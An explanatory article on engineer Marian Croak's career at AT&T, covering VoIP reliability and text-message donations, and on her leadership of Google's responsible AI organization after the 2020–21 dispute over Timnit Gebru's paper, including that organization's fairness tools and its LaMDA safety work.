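# Marian Croak and Google's Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology organization

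## What had Marian Croak done before leading responsible AI at Google?

Marian Croak is an American engineer who spent three decades at Bell Labs and AT&T and holds more than 200 patents. She is best known for her work on Voice over Internet Protocol (VoIP), which carries calls over the internet as packets of data. In February 2021, while Google was in open dispute with its own responsible AI researchers, the company put her in charge of its research teams in that field. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described the reorganization as a move to stabilize those groups.

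Responsible AI is work meant to make AI systems fair, safe, private and understandable, and to limit the harm they do. Google guides that work with its AI Principles, which state how the company will develop and use AI. It first published them in 2018 and has since revised them. *Google AI Principles* (Design Principles FTW, 2024) reproduces a version that lists aims, beginning with social benefit, and commits Google to naming areas of application it will not pursue.

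### From social psychology to the telephone network

Croak graduated from Princeton in 1977 and completed a PhD in quantitative analysis and social psychology at the University of Southern California in 1982. She told Moghadam (2021), in *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google*, that her dissertation looked at the societal factors behind bias between groups and behind altruistic behavior. She told the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), in *Positively connected*, that while growing up in New York she had often seen people walk past others who needed help, and that she wanted to learn how to make helping more common. Bias between groups, which she had studied in people, later became a central subject of responsible AI research.

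In 1982, a recruiter from Bell Labs, the telephone company AT&T's research laboratories, noticed Croak at a university career fair. She started there in the Human Factors division, which studied how technology could serve the people who use it, then moved into network engineering. USC Viterbi's *Sending Your Voice Over the Internet?* describes an early meeting at which she pointed out that divisions of the company were not communicating with each other. The engineers in the room took it badly, but a vice president then came over and thanked her for being honest.

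By the 1990s AT&T was running its old voice network alongside a new digital network for internet traffic. Croak and her colleagues thought this wasteful and asked why the internet could not carry voice calls too.

### Carrying speech in packets

In a traditional telephone call, the network reserves a path, called a circuit, for the two callers until they hang up. On a digital telephone network, the circuit carries 64,000 bits per second in each direction, even when nobody is speaking. Reserving the circuit wastes capacity during silences, but it keeps the speech in order and at an even pace.

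Internet protocol reserves no capacity for a call. The caller's device turns the voice into numbers and splits the stream into packets, typically with 20 milliseconds of speech in each, so that fifty packets leave every second. Each packet carries an address and a sequence number and travels separately through the network, alongside other people's emails and web pages. Sharing the lines makes the system cheap, but it also means that packets can arrive late or get lost. A computer downloading a file can wait for a late packet or request a lost one again, but that takes too long in a conversation.

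Delay is the time speech takes to travel from the speaker's mouth to the listener's ear. Once it passes roughly 150 milliseconds in one direction, people begin to talk over each other. Jitter is variation in that delay. Packets that left 20 milliseconds apart may arrive 5 milliseconds apart and then 50, and speech played as it arrived would stutter. The receiving device therefore holds packets in a short queue called a buffer and plays them out evenly. A longer buffer loses fewer packets but adds delay. With a 60-millisecond buffer, a packet that comes 80 milliseconds behind schedule is too late to be played. A 100-millisecond buffer would save that packet, but every word of the call would arrive 40 milliseconds later.

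Packet loss leaves gaps in the sound. Software can cover a single missing packet by stretching the sound around it, but a burst of losses removes a syllable or a word. AT&T researchers found that moving a burst of noise from the start of a call to the end could greatly change how good the call seemed, because listeners forget early faults, according to IT World Canada's *Trying to measure VoIP call quality*. The average loss rate is therefore a poor guide to what a customer heard.

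When Croak's team began its experiments, some internet calling systems already existed, but they were proprietary and did not scale, she told Friedman and Burr (2021) in *Googler Marian Croak is now in the Inventors Hall of Fame*. The team wanted an open, reliable system that could support billions of calls a day. For a carrier of AT&T's size, that meant connecting internet calls to the ordinary telephones most customers still owned, keeping voice packets moving when other traffic was heavy, routing around failed equipment, and quickly detecting and locating problems with calls.

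US Patent 7,599,359, cited in the National Inventors Hall of Fame's *10 Things You Need to Know About Marian Croak* (2021), deals with that last problem. Croak shares the October 2009 patent with Hossein Eslambolchi, a frequent co-inventor at AT&T. It covers a method of monitoring a network's performance from end to end. According to PatSnap's summary, *Method and apparatus for monitoring end-to-end performance in a network*, the method is needed because a provider that monitors only the core of the network often does not see the service that customers experience.

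Suppose, for illustration, that the core handles 99.99% of calls correctly and the local connection at each end handles 99%. A monitor on the core would record one failure in 10,000 calls, but customers would experience about 200, because a call fails if any of the three parts fails.

Other patents by the same pair take the same approach. *Method and apparatus for determining a direct measure of quality* (Croak and Eslambolchi, 2013) describes collecting measurements from the parts of a packet network, estimating the reliability of the access links, and using both to calculate a figure for the whole path. An earlier application, *Method and apparatus for providing end-to-end call completion status* (Croak and Eslambolchi, 2009), describes counting a defect when a call fails to complete, instead of counting separate events at individual pieces of equipment.

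Croak was not the sole inventor of internet calling, and the patent that the Hall of Fame cites does not cover the basic idea. College Board's *Pioneers in Computer Science* says VoIP "has many parents". Henning Schulzrinne and Jonathan Rosenberg, for example, are known for their work on the Session Initiation Protocol, a standard for setting up and ending internet calls. Sources also disagree on how many of Croak's patents relate to VoIP. USC Viterbi says all 200-odd do, while NCWIT, the National Center for Women & Information Technology, says nearly half, which fits better with the range of subjects she worked on.

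Croak's role was to help make packet voice reliable enough for a national carrier and to persuade AT&T to use it. Many at the company favored Asynchronous Transfer Mode, a rival technology that sends data in small, fixed-size cells along paths set up in advance, somewhat like the older telephone circuits. Croak thought AT&T was about to make a mistake. She recalled in 2014 that she looked for a few coworkers who agreed with her, and together they won others over. Opponents called the internet a toy and doubted that it could match the voice network in quality or scale. Croak told Friedman and Burr that the doubters were right at the time, because the system was neither working nor reliable, and that their criticism helped her improve it.

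AT&T's senior leaders eventually adopted the technology for the core network, and some of the people who had argued against it came to work in Croak's organization. She told Moghadam that the organization had to combine fast-moving internet specialists with methodical telephone engineers, and that there were "huge conflicts". Croak has given conflicting accounts of when the work began, placing it both before the web browser arrived and in the late 1990s, after Netscape had released one.

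Croak, a prolific inventor, rose to senior vice president of applications and services infrastructure at AT&T. By the time she left in 2014, she supervised more than 2,000 engineers and computer scientists and managed more than 500 programs, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Marian R. Croak*.

### Giving by text message

Croak's other well-known invention was a system for donating money by text message. It grew out of voting for the television contest *American Idol*. Viewers voted by calling a toll-free number, and the calls overloaded AT&T's network. From 2003 the company let them vote by text message, which reduced the load on the voice lines. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, Croak saw that a similar system could collect donations. AT&T filed for a patent that October, with Croak and Eslambolchi as inventors, and the Patent Office granted it in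 May 2010 as US Patent 7,715,368, for "dynamically debiting a donation amount".

The donor texts a keyword to a short number. The phone company identifies the charity from the message and adds a fixed sum, usually $5 or $10 in the early years, to the donor's phone bill. Once the donor has paid the bill, the company passes the money on, usually through a nonprofit intermediary, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Two charities test $25 text gifts* describes. The donor doesn't need a credit card or have to fill in a form. Croak had hoped that the money would reach people in need immediately, but the billing system delayed it. Charities had to wait about two months for their funds, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rethinking how to calculate mobile giving's benefits*, and carriers typically kept between 2 and 10 percent.

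The National Inventors Hall of Fame credits the text-donation technology with raising $130,000 for relief after Hurricane Katrina, and puts text donations after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti at $43 million. More than $32 million of the Haiti money went to the American Red Cross in $10 gifts (US Black Engineer, 2026), which works out to over three million messages.

It is hard to say how much of this came from Croak's patent. Salon's *American Idol gave rise to text–to–donate fundraising* (2013) points out that AT&T was not necessarily the first company to put the idea into practice. The founder of mGive, which processes text donations for charities, drew inspiration partly from phone companies' campaigns for Katrina and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, and the tsunami came before AT&T's patent application. The patent also may not cover every version of the system. AT&T did not try to keep the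 method to itself, and Croak said that "everybody can use it."

### Google before 2021

Croak joined Google in late 2014 as a vice president and first worked on extending internet access in poorer countries. Her teams laid fiber in Africa and installed public Wi-Fi in India's railway stations, which she believed was probably the country's first very large Wi-Fi deployment. She also worked on Project Loon, which used high-altitude balloons to reach places without a connection, and explored what could be done in countries such as Cuba that were not yet open to the internet. She told Friedman and Burr that the job merged technology, policy and government affairs. She then spent a few years adapting Google's products for people who were just coming online.

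She then moved to site reliability engineering, the branch of Google that keeps its services running. Its engineers treat breakdowns as a software problem. They decide how reliable a service has to be, measure whether it meets that standard, automate routine repairs and trace the causes of failures. A target of 99.9% availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, and a team that has used up its allowance has reason to stop adding features and fix what is breaking. Croak was responsible for this work for advertising, YouTube and Google's internal corporate systems. She told the Patent Office that it was close to what she had done at AT&T.

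During the same period she led a leadership group for Black employees at Google. She said that in this role she represented about 4,000 people and worked on racial equity inside and outside the company. The Hall of Fame's list of her posts from 1982 onward includes no job in AI before 2021. She came to responsible AI with long experience of making large systems dependable and getting hostile teams to cooperate. She also had a doctorate on how groups treat each other, but no record of research in responsible AI.

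### Honours

Croak won Edison Patent Awards in 2013 and 2014, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Marian Croak*. In 2022 she and the ophthalmologist Patricia Bath became the first Black women in the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Croak for her VoIP work. The National Academy of Engineering and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences also admitted her that year.

In 2026, the engineering society IEEE gave Croak its Founders Medal for technical and managerial leadership in putting packet voice networking into practice, according to NCWIT's *Marian Rogers Croak*. In its announcement, IEEE (2025) credited her with pioneering VoIP technologies and mobile donation platforms, and with leadership that "continues to influence responsible AI development". NCWIT gave her its Pioneer in Tech Award the same year for her contributions to communications technology and "responsible innovation".

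## Why did Google put Croak in charge in February 2021, and how did its researchers respond?

Google gave Croak the job eleven weeks after Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its Ethical AI team, left in a dispute over a research paper. The team had about a dozen people and belonged to Google Brain, the company's most prominent AI laboratory. Margaret Mitchell formed it in 2017, and Gebru joined her as co-leader in September 2018. The team studied how AI systems can harm people, especially those in marginalized groups, and advised Google's product teams. Other groups at Google also worked on responsible AI, but *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes them as more closely tied to the company's business priorities.

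### The paper and Gebru's departure

In September 2020, Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, decided to write about the risks of large language models, AI systems that learn language from huge collections of text. Mitchell and three other members of the team joined them. Their paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", brought together earlier findings on the energy used in training and on the difficulty of documenting bias in such large collections. It contained no new experiments. The models it discussed included BERT, which Google used in its search engine.

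Croak sat on the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel Google had added after employees protested against a military AI contract, and Gebru mentioned the paper to her. According to Simonite, Croak said it sounded interesting and asked for a copy, but the dispute broke out before Gebru could send one.

In 2020, Google tightened its control over what its scientists published. Under a new "sensitive topics" review, it asked them to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up subjects such as facial analysis. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) lists bias in Google's own services among those topics. In at least three cases, the company asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020).

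In late November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names by November 27, the day after Thanksgiving. The authors had already submitted the paper to a conference. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's supposed flaws, with instructions to read it to Gebru but not send it. Gebru wrote a six-page response and asked how she might revise the paper.

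On December 1 she offered Kacholia to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had time to make sure her team would be stable. She also wrote to a mailing list for women at Google Brain, urging them to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference".

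Kacholia rejected the conditions on December 2 and ended Gebru's employment immediately. She gave as her reason Gebru's message to the mailing list, which she called "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Gebru had said she would leave if Google refused her conditions, but she had not set a date, and Google chose one without her agreement.

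Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, defended the decision in an email to staff. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the email alongside Gebru's message. Dean wrote that the authors had given reviewers a day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru countered that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for feedback and had warned the policy and public relations staff before writing it. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reports that several researchers said Google did not enforce the two-week rule evenly.

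The conference later accepted the paper. Authors can usually add missing citations, so Dean's complaint about the content is a weak explanation for the order to retract it. Late submission is a better explanation, but it does not explain why Google would not give Gebru the objections in writing. Google said its managers feared she would spread them around the company.

### Demands from the team

A few days after Gebru's departure, Croak moderated a meeting where Dean and Kacholia met with researchers and the Black Googlers Network, an employee group. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised a review of what had happened.

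On December 16, Alex Hanna, a researcher on the Ethical AI team, sent management the team's demands. The researchers wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior position, Dean and Kacholia to apologize to her, and Kacholia to be removed from their reporting chain. They wrote that their work had to be free to challenge Google's "short-term interests" and its plans for making money (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020, *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*). They also wanted Google to be open about how it reviewed papers, according to Reuters' *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing*. More than 2,600 employees had signed a separate petition. NPR's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted* (2020) reports that the team also pleaded with Google not to punish Gebru's supporters.

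By January 19, Google had locked Mitchell out of its systems. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2021) that she had been running automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google said its security systems had detected an account that "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with outside accounts. These descriptions could both be true. A person familiar with the matter later told Bloomberg that Mitchell had been sending her correspondence with Gebru about discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and other email addresses.

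Complaints about publication soon extended beyond Gebru's case. On February 8, Google researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote an internal email about changes company lawyers had made to a paper he co-authored on extracting training data from language models. He said the changes played down the problems and removed references to Google's own technology, and compared them to "Big Brother stepping in".

### The reorganization

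Bloomberg's *Google to centralise AI ethics team amid anger over researcher's exit* (2021) first reported Croak's appointment on the night of February 17, and Google confirmed it the next day. Croak would lead a new Responsible AI Research and Engineering Center of Expertise within Google Research and report to Dean. Ten teams working on ethics, fairness and accessibility, including Ethical AI, would report to her, according to KTVZ's *Google reshuffles AI team leadership after researcher's controversial departure*. Kacholia would no longer oversee these researchers.

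Google presented the new center as a way to join research to engineering. Croak told Moghadam that the company needed researchers and applied engineers to design frameworks, software and best practices together. She also planned to look for gaps in the AI systems Google had deployed or was designing.

Google's work on responsible AI had been poorly coordinated. In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two responsible AI teams attended, but nobody invited the Ethical AI team, which was studying the risks of the same technology. Mitchell had sometimes written code for product teams herself because Google did not regularly assign engineers to that work. One executive in charge of both researchers and engineers could divide the work and deal with product teams on behalf of all ten groups.

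The other purpose was to calm things down after months of chaos, according to Bloomberg. Moving the researchers out from under Kacholia met one of the December demands. However, Dean, who had written that he and Kacholia made the final decision on the paper, kept authority over the researchers through Croak.

Google's announcement stressed Croak's decades in technology and her patents. She had also acted as a go-between in the dispute. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) pointed out that none of her work related directly to ethical AI.

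### Croak's call for diplomacy

In the launch interview, Croak said that responsible AI was a new field and that people disagreed about its basic terms. "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" she asked. She said the conflict could be polarizing and that she wanted people to discuss it "in a more diplomatic way".

Definitions of fairness do conflict. Suppose a court uses a tool to predict who will commit another crime. In one group, 50 of every 100 people will reoffend, and in another, 20 of every 100. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags will reoffend. A flagged person is therefore equally likely to reoffend in either group, which is one definition of fairness. But the tool wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend, and only 4 of the 80 in the second. By a definition that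 compares those error rates, the tool is unfair to the first group, whose rate is four times as high.

In Google's dispute with Gebru, Dean had objected to the paper's timing and its coverage of other research, and had not mentioned its definition of fairness. VentureBeat noted that Google's blog post and video did not mention Gebru or Mitchell. Croak did not discuss large language models in the video.

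Croak also compared the task to her work on VoIP, where she said the conflict between internet specialists and telephone engineers had settled "over time".

One researcher at Google told Simonite that Gebru's behavior was "very far outside the norm", and a Google employee said some people avoided certain technical subjects for fear of being drawn into arguments about race and gender. Others suspected a turf battle, in which responsible AI groups closer to the product teams felt Gebru and her co-authors were encroaching on their work. Shared goals and a common manager might ease quarrels like these.

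The comparison is much weaker for the dispute over the paper. At AT&T, engineers disagreed about whether a technology would work, and Croak's team could answer the doubters by building it. Building a system could not settle whether Google's employees may publish criticism of Google. That depends on who approves their papers, and the researchers were challenging the people who did. The researchers also accused the company of mistreating women and Black employees, which more polite discussion would not fix.

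It is unclear who first wanted the paper stopped, or why, so nobody has proved that Google suppressed it to protect its products. But the sensitive topics review, the three cases that Reuters found and Carlini's complaint suggest a conflict over publication that went well beyond one researcher's manner. Croak had been a blunt critic at Bell Labs, where a vice president thanked her for her honesty, whereas Kacholia treated Gebru's blunt message to colleagues as a reason to end Gebru's employment at once.

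### The researchers' response

Members of the Ethical AI team learned of their new leader from Bloomberg's story, before a meeting on February 18 confirmed the appointment. Mitchell, still locked out, wrote on Twitter: "And this is how I find out." She added that Google seemed to have erased her and taken her team, according to Android Central's *Google hopes appointing a Black woman to lead its AI teams*.

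Gebru accused Google of trying to "neutralize one Black woman with another", the Taipei Times reported. She told VentureBeat that she had admired Croak and confided in her, and that it was "incredibly hurtful to see her legitimizing" what Dean and his subordinates had done. On Twitter she said this began with the December meeting that Croak had moderated, which she called a "gaslighting session". Hanna wrote that there was "zero accountability" for the previous three months.

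An anonymous employee described morale in the ethical AI group as "pretty low". The group was one of Croak's ten teams, but its members made most of the public comments. Bloomberg found in April that some other researchers working on responsible AI were more hopeful about their prospects at Google, but they declined to be quoted.

### Mitchell's dismissal and Bengio's resignation

On February 19, Google told employees that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit, but did not disclose the findings. In a memo, Dean admitted that the company should have shown "more sensitivity" over her departure and apologized, though not to Gebru directly. Google would tie part of the pay of vice presidents and above to diversity goals, assign more staff to employee retention, streamline the publication of research, and adopt new procedures for sensitive departures.

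Reports differ on who sent the message, but all attribute the apology in it to Dean. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, and The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* say Pichai sent it, citing Bloomberg. Axios, which obtained the memo, and CNN's *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits* name Dean as its author. The confusion may have begun with an early Bloomberg report, which described an email that "included comments by Jeff Dean".

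Dean also told a staff meeting that day that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules, according to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Ghahramani said that Google needed to accept the discomfort of self-critical research. But one of Dean's February memos gave the legal department a permanent role in reviewing sensitive work, Bloomberg reported, so clearer rules would not necessarily let researchers publish more freely.

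Hours after the apology, Google fired Mitchell. The company said it had found "multiple violations of our code of conduct" and of its security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Mitchell told VentureBeat that she was "confused and hurting".

Some later accounts get the order of events wrong. *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, opens by saying that Google restructured after dismissing both researchers, but its own list of events puts Mitchell's dismissal a day after the announcement. When Google placed the team under Croak, Mitchell was suspended but still an employee, and the team's other leader was already gone.

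Bengio resigned on April 6. Gebru and Mitchell had both considered him an ally, and the reorganization had reduced his responsibilities by moving the Ethical AI team to Croak. *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) reports that his farewell email did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the dispute. He went to Apple after 14 years at Google. Management had told the team that it would replace Gebru and Mitchell at some point, but that month the team still had no leads of its own, and Hanna said, "It still feels like we're in a holding pattern."

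## What does Croak mean by responsible AI, and what did the organization produce?

In March 2022, a year into the job, Croak defined responsible AI as "the technical realization of our AI Principles". In *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022), she said that Google needed to understand how its AI systems perform on fairness, transparency, interpretability, robustness and privacy, and to fix any gaps. A system is interpretable if people can tell why it gave a particular answer, and robust if it keeps working in conditions unlike those of its training. Her organization also checked whether product teams were adopting "smart practices", methods that had already worked in other Google projects.

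The approach resembles Croak's earlier work in site reliability. Jen Gennai's Responsible Innovation team reviewed projects against the Principles, while Croak's organization did the research and built the tools. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes the Product Maturity Model Assessment, a questionnaire the organization gave product teams in June 2022. Teams answer technical questions about their models, receive a maturity level and see what they need to do to reach the next one. The answers show whether a team follows the recommended practices, which is easier to determine than whether its users benefit.

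At that time the Principles consisted of seven objectives and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. The fairness objective was to avoid "unjust impacts on people". It did not specify which of the conflicting mathematical definitions of fairness applied, so Croak's question from the launch interview about whose definition to use remained open.

In February 2025 Google replaced the text of the Principles with three broad commitments: bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. It dropped the list of excluded applications, which had covered weapons and surveillance that violates international norms, though the new version still refers to international law and human rights. Croak's definition rests on the Principles, so its scope changed when Google rewrote them. Her teams can still measure bias the same way, but building a weapon that passed all their tests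 would no longer break an explicit promise. On its web page, Google Research's *Responsible AI*, the organization still described its job in August 2026 as putting the Principles into practice.

### The research groups

Google Research's *RAI-HCT Highlights* collects nine blog posts from March 2023 to January 2024, each introducing one group. Most of the posts are titled *Responsible AI at Google Research*.

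Three groups studied the social context of the technology. The Impact Lab examined effects on human rights and inequality. At its Equitable AI Research Roundtable, outside experts in education, law and economic development advised Google's researchers (Smith-Loud, 2023). The Technology, AI, Society and Culture team studied how AI works for people in different cultures, including how to test for unfairness in the global south (Wilcox, 2023). *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI* (Martin, 2023) introduces a third group, which tried to put knowledge about social circumstances into a form that developers could use. This group supplied terms about ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation to the makers of Perspective, a Google tool that detects toxic comments.

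Other groups looked for failures in the models themselves. The Context in AI Research team began with health data. Heller (2023) explains that two models can do equally well on test data but very differently elsewhere, because one relies on a coincidence in its training data. In medical imaging, for example, a model that has learned to associate a disease with old age may miss it in a young patient.

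The Perception Fairness team worked on images and video (Ricco and Prabhu, 2023). It helped analyze 12 years of American television for differences in screen and speaking time by skin tone, gender and age. The study covered more than 440 hours of programming (Croak, 2023, *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*).

A group called Building Responsible AI Data and Solutions tested generative AI with prompts likely to make it fail. Meier-Hellstern (2023), its director, distinguishes prompts that openly request harmful output from innocent prompts that produce it. Her slides from that February, *Responsible AI for Generative Models* (2023), include the prompt "photo of clothing for a wedding". An image system could fail by showing clothes from only one culture. Meier-Hellstern was working at Google DeepMind by May 2024, when she presented *Scaling Responsible AI for Generative Models* (2024).

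People + AI Research (PAIR) made tools for understanding and controlling models. Dixon and Terry (2023) describe a way to build a good detector of abusive text from as few as 80 examples, so that a small organization could respond to a new form of harassment within a day. The user experience team brought designers into product development. It also worked with Howard University on a dataset of African American English speech, which the university owns, because speech recognition makes more mistakes with Black speakers (Çakmakli, 2024). AI for Social Good worked on humanitarian and environmental problems.

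Sources disagree on how many teams Croak started with. Reuters counted ten, including teams for accessibility, social good and fairness in health algorithms, according to Telecompaper's *Google appoints head of new centre on responsible AI* (2021). Google gave the same number in a statement in Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021). But Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) quotes Tulsee Doshi, the organization's head of product, as saying there were "initially five or six different teams". Google wrote in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that it had merged "dozens of research and technical teams".

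The most likely explanation is that they counted units of different sizes. Meier-Hellstern's 2023 slides divide the organization into five research areas, alongside staff for product management, program management and user experience. Doshi's figure fits these large branches, while the higher figures fit the smaller teams inside them. Accessibility's later move to another part of Google accounts for only one team. The organization's boundaries were also loose. Doshi placed research on visual perception outside it in 2022, yet the 2023 series includes Perception Fairness.

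### Data cards and the Translate dataset

A data card is a structured document that records how people made a dataset, what it contains and what uses it suits. Data cards build on work by the Ethical AI team's former leaders. Gebru led the proposal for datasheets, which document datasets, and Mitchell led the proposal for model cards, which document trained models. In 2023, Heller thanked them both for their influence.

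One early card accompanied a dataset that Google Translate's researchers made to study gender errors. Spanish speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence. A biography might introduce a chemist named Ana and continue "Ganó un premio" ("won a prize"). The English translation needs a pronoun, but a system that translates one sentence at a time has no information about who won, and may write "he". A system that also uses the previous sentence can identify Ana as the winner.

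To test such systems, the researchers collected Wikipedia biographies of people from 90 countries, with men and women equally represented, and had them translated. Because they knew each person's gender, they could count the gender errors. Models that took the surrounding text into account made 67% fewer than models that translated sentence by sentence, according to Google's 2022 update.

Gennai's reviewers recommended that the Translate team publish a data card, and Mahima Pushkarna, a designer in Croak's organization, helped create it. The card is useful because later users could easily miss the dataset's limits. The dataset covers only translation between English and Spanish and between English and German, and it draws on Wikipedia, which had few biographies of nonbinary people. A good score on it doesn't prove that a system handles gender well in every language.

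The 67% improvement came from the Translate team's new models, not from the card. Documentation helps only if people write it and others read it. Pushkarna's colleagues released a Data Cards Playbook in 2022, based on the experience of more than 20 Google teams, to make cards easier to write. Researchers in Croak's organization also adapted datasheets for health care. They found that people in the field used such documents inconsistently despite incentives to adopt them, according to a summary on Google Research's page.

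### The Monk Skin Tone Scale

Grant and Bass note that Gebru is best known for research showing that facial recognition works better on white people than on Black people. *Gender Shades* (2018) helped persuade developers to test their image systems on a wider range of people, which requires a way to sort pictures by skin tone.

Most of the industry used the Fitzpatrick scale, which a Harvard dermatologist developed in 1975 to judge how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Its six shades lean toward lighter skin, which burns more easily. Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies discrimination by skin tone, designed a ten-shade alternative based on his research in the United States and Brazil. Croak's organization worked with him to test the scale for machine learning, and Google released it publicly in 2022.

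A coarse skin-tone scale can hide a serious fault. Suppose a camera fails to find 2% of faces in one dark shade and 10% in a darker one. If the scale puts both shades in the same category, and the test has the same number of pictures of each, the developer sees a 6% failure rate and does not learn that the camera fails five times as often on the darker shade.

However, adding shades makes photos harder to label, because similar shades are hard to tell apart, especially in poor light. It also leaves fewer photos for each shade. If a developer divides 1,000 test photos evenly among ten shades, each shade has 100, and one missed face changes its failure rate by one percentage point. With forty shades, each has 25, and one missed face changes the rate by four percentage points.

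In a US study by Google's researchers, participants found Monk's scale more inclusive than Fitzpatrick's and better at representing their own skin. They considered it just as representative as a cosmetics company's 40-shade palette. Google has since used the scale in the Pixel 7 phone, Google Photos and Image Search, where people looking for makeup can narrow the results by skin tone. The study supports the choice of ten shades, but it did not measure whether these products work better for people with dark skin. Google's 2022 case study gives no error rates from before and after the change.

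### Counterfactual logit pairing

Software that detects abusive comments learns from comments that people have labeled. If many of the labeled comments containing "lesbian" are insults, the software may treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. Croak's 2022 review gives the example of "I am a man" and "I am a lesbian", two harmless sentences that such software may judge differently. Her organization released a software library for counterfactual logit pairing, a training method that reduces this difference.

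A classifier of this kind first calculates a score called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. It then converts the logit into a probability that the comment is abusive. A logit of 0 means 50%, and lower logits mean lower probabilities. The method takes a training sentence, *x*, makes a copy, *x′*, with a different identity term, and adds a penalty if their logits differ:

loss = ℓ(*x*, *y*) + λ × |*z*(*x*) − *z*(*x′*)|

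The first part, ℓ, is the ordinary training loss, which grows as the prediction for *x* moves away from the correct label, *y*. The second part is the gap between the two logits, *z*, multiplied by λ, a weight the developer chooses. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total over all the examples.

In this example, all the numbers are illustrative. The training data contains "I am a man", correctly labeled as harmless, and λ is 1.

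| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "I am a man" | −3.0 | −2.9 |
| Probability of abuse | 5% | 5% |
| Logit for "I am a lesbian" | 0.5 | −2.7 |
| Probability of abuse | 62% | 6% |
| Ordinary loss on "I am a man" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Penalty for the gap | 3.50 | 0.20 |
| Total loss | 3.55 | 0.25 |

Before the change, the model handles "I am a man" almost perfectly, so ordinary training on that sentence barely changes the model. The penalty reveals the problem with the other sentence, "I am a lesbian." If the system flags anything scoring above 50%, it would have flagged that sentence before the change but not after.

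The penalty alone would not be enough, because a model could remove the gap by giving both sentences a logit of 0.5 and wrongly flagging both. The ordinary loss discourages this because it would rise from 0.05 to 0.97. Developers also have to decide which sentences to pair. The same sentence can be an insulting stereotype about one group and merely odd about another, and a model should not have to score those two versions alike. The method also does not address identity terms that developers have not thought to include.

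### Search results and LaMDA

A related technique, counterfactual data augmentation, adds altered sentences to the training data instead of penalizing gaps. In her review, Croak credits her organization's past research on the technique with helping to improve SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit content. She wrote that this reduced "unexpected shocking Search results by 30%", especially in searches about ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender.

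The review does not explain how Google decided that a result was shocking, how it sampled searches, or how many such results there were initially. A 30% reduction could mean a fall from 10 in every million searches to 7, or from 10,000 to 7,000. Croak names a real product and a plausible method, but outsiders cannot check the claim or judge the size of the reduction from what she published there.

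Croak also co-wrote the 2022 paper on LaMDA, a Google language model built for conversation. Its largest version had 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and other web text. The researchers wrote safety rules based on the AI Principles. They paid workers to talk with the model, sometimes trying to provoke it, and to label replies that broke the rules.

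Using those labels, the researchers trained LaMDA to predict whether its own replies were safe. At each turn of a conversation, it produced several possible replies, discarded any whose predicted safety score was too low, and chose the best of the rest. People then judged the finished system's replies against the same rules, and its overall safety score was the share of replies that broke none of them.

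Google says LaMDA had gone through eleven reviews under the AI Principles by the end of 2022. The company's senior review council considered the model twice that year and chose further testing over a faster launch. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google opened Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, to the public.

### Croak's views from 2022 to 2026

Croak has argued that responsible AI is good for Google's business. In May 2021 she said that unethical work "severely damages the brand". Croak and Gennai wrote in *Responsible AI* (January 2023) that "responsibly and ethically developed products become successful products".

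At a Google event in New York in November 2022, Croak said AI could bring "immense social benefits" but, because it affects so many people, could also be "very destructive" if the company gets it wrong, according to Axios' *Unleash all this creativity*. She mentioned biased and toxic output, faked images that damage trust in news, and misinformation. She said the Principles put users and safety above Google's usual business considerations, and that she did not want them to "just be words on paper", as Gizmodo's *Google Tries to Course Correct on Responsible AI* reports. She hoped to build responsible AI into the company's technical infrastructure.

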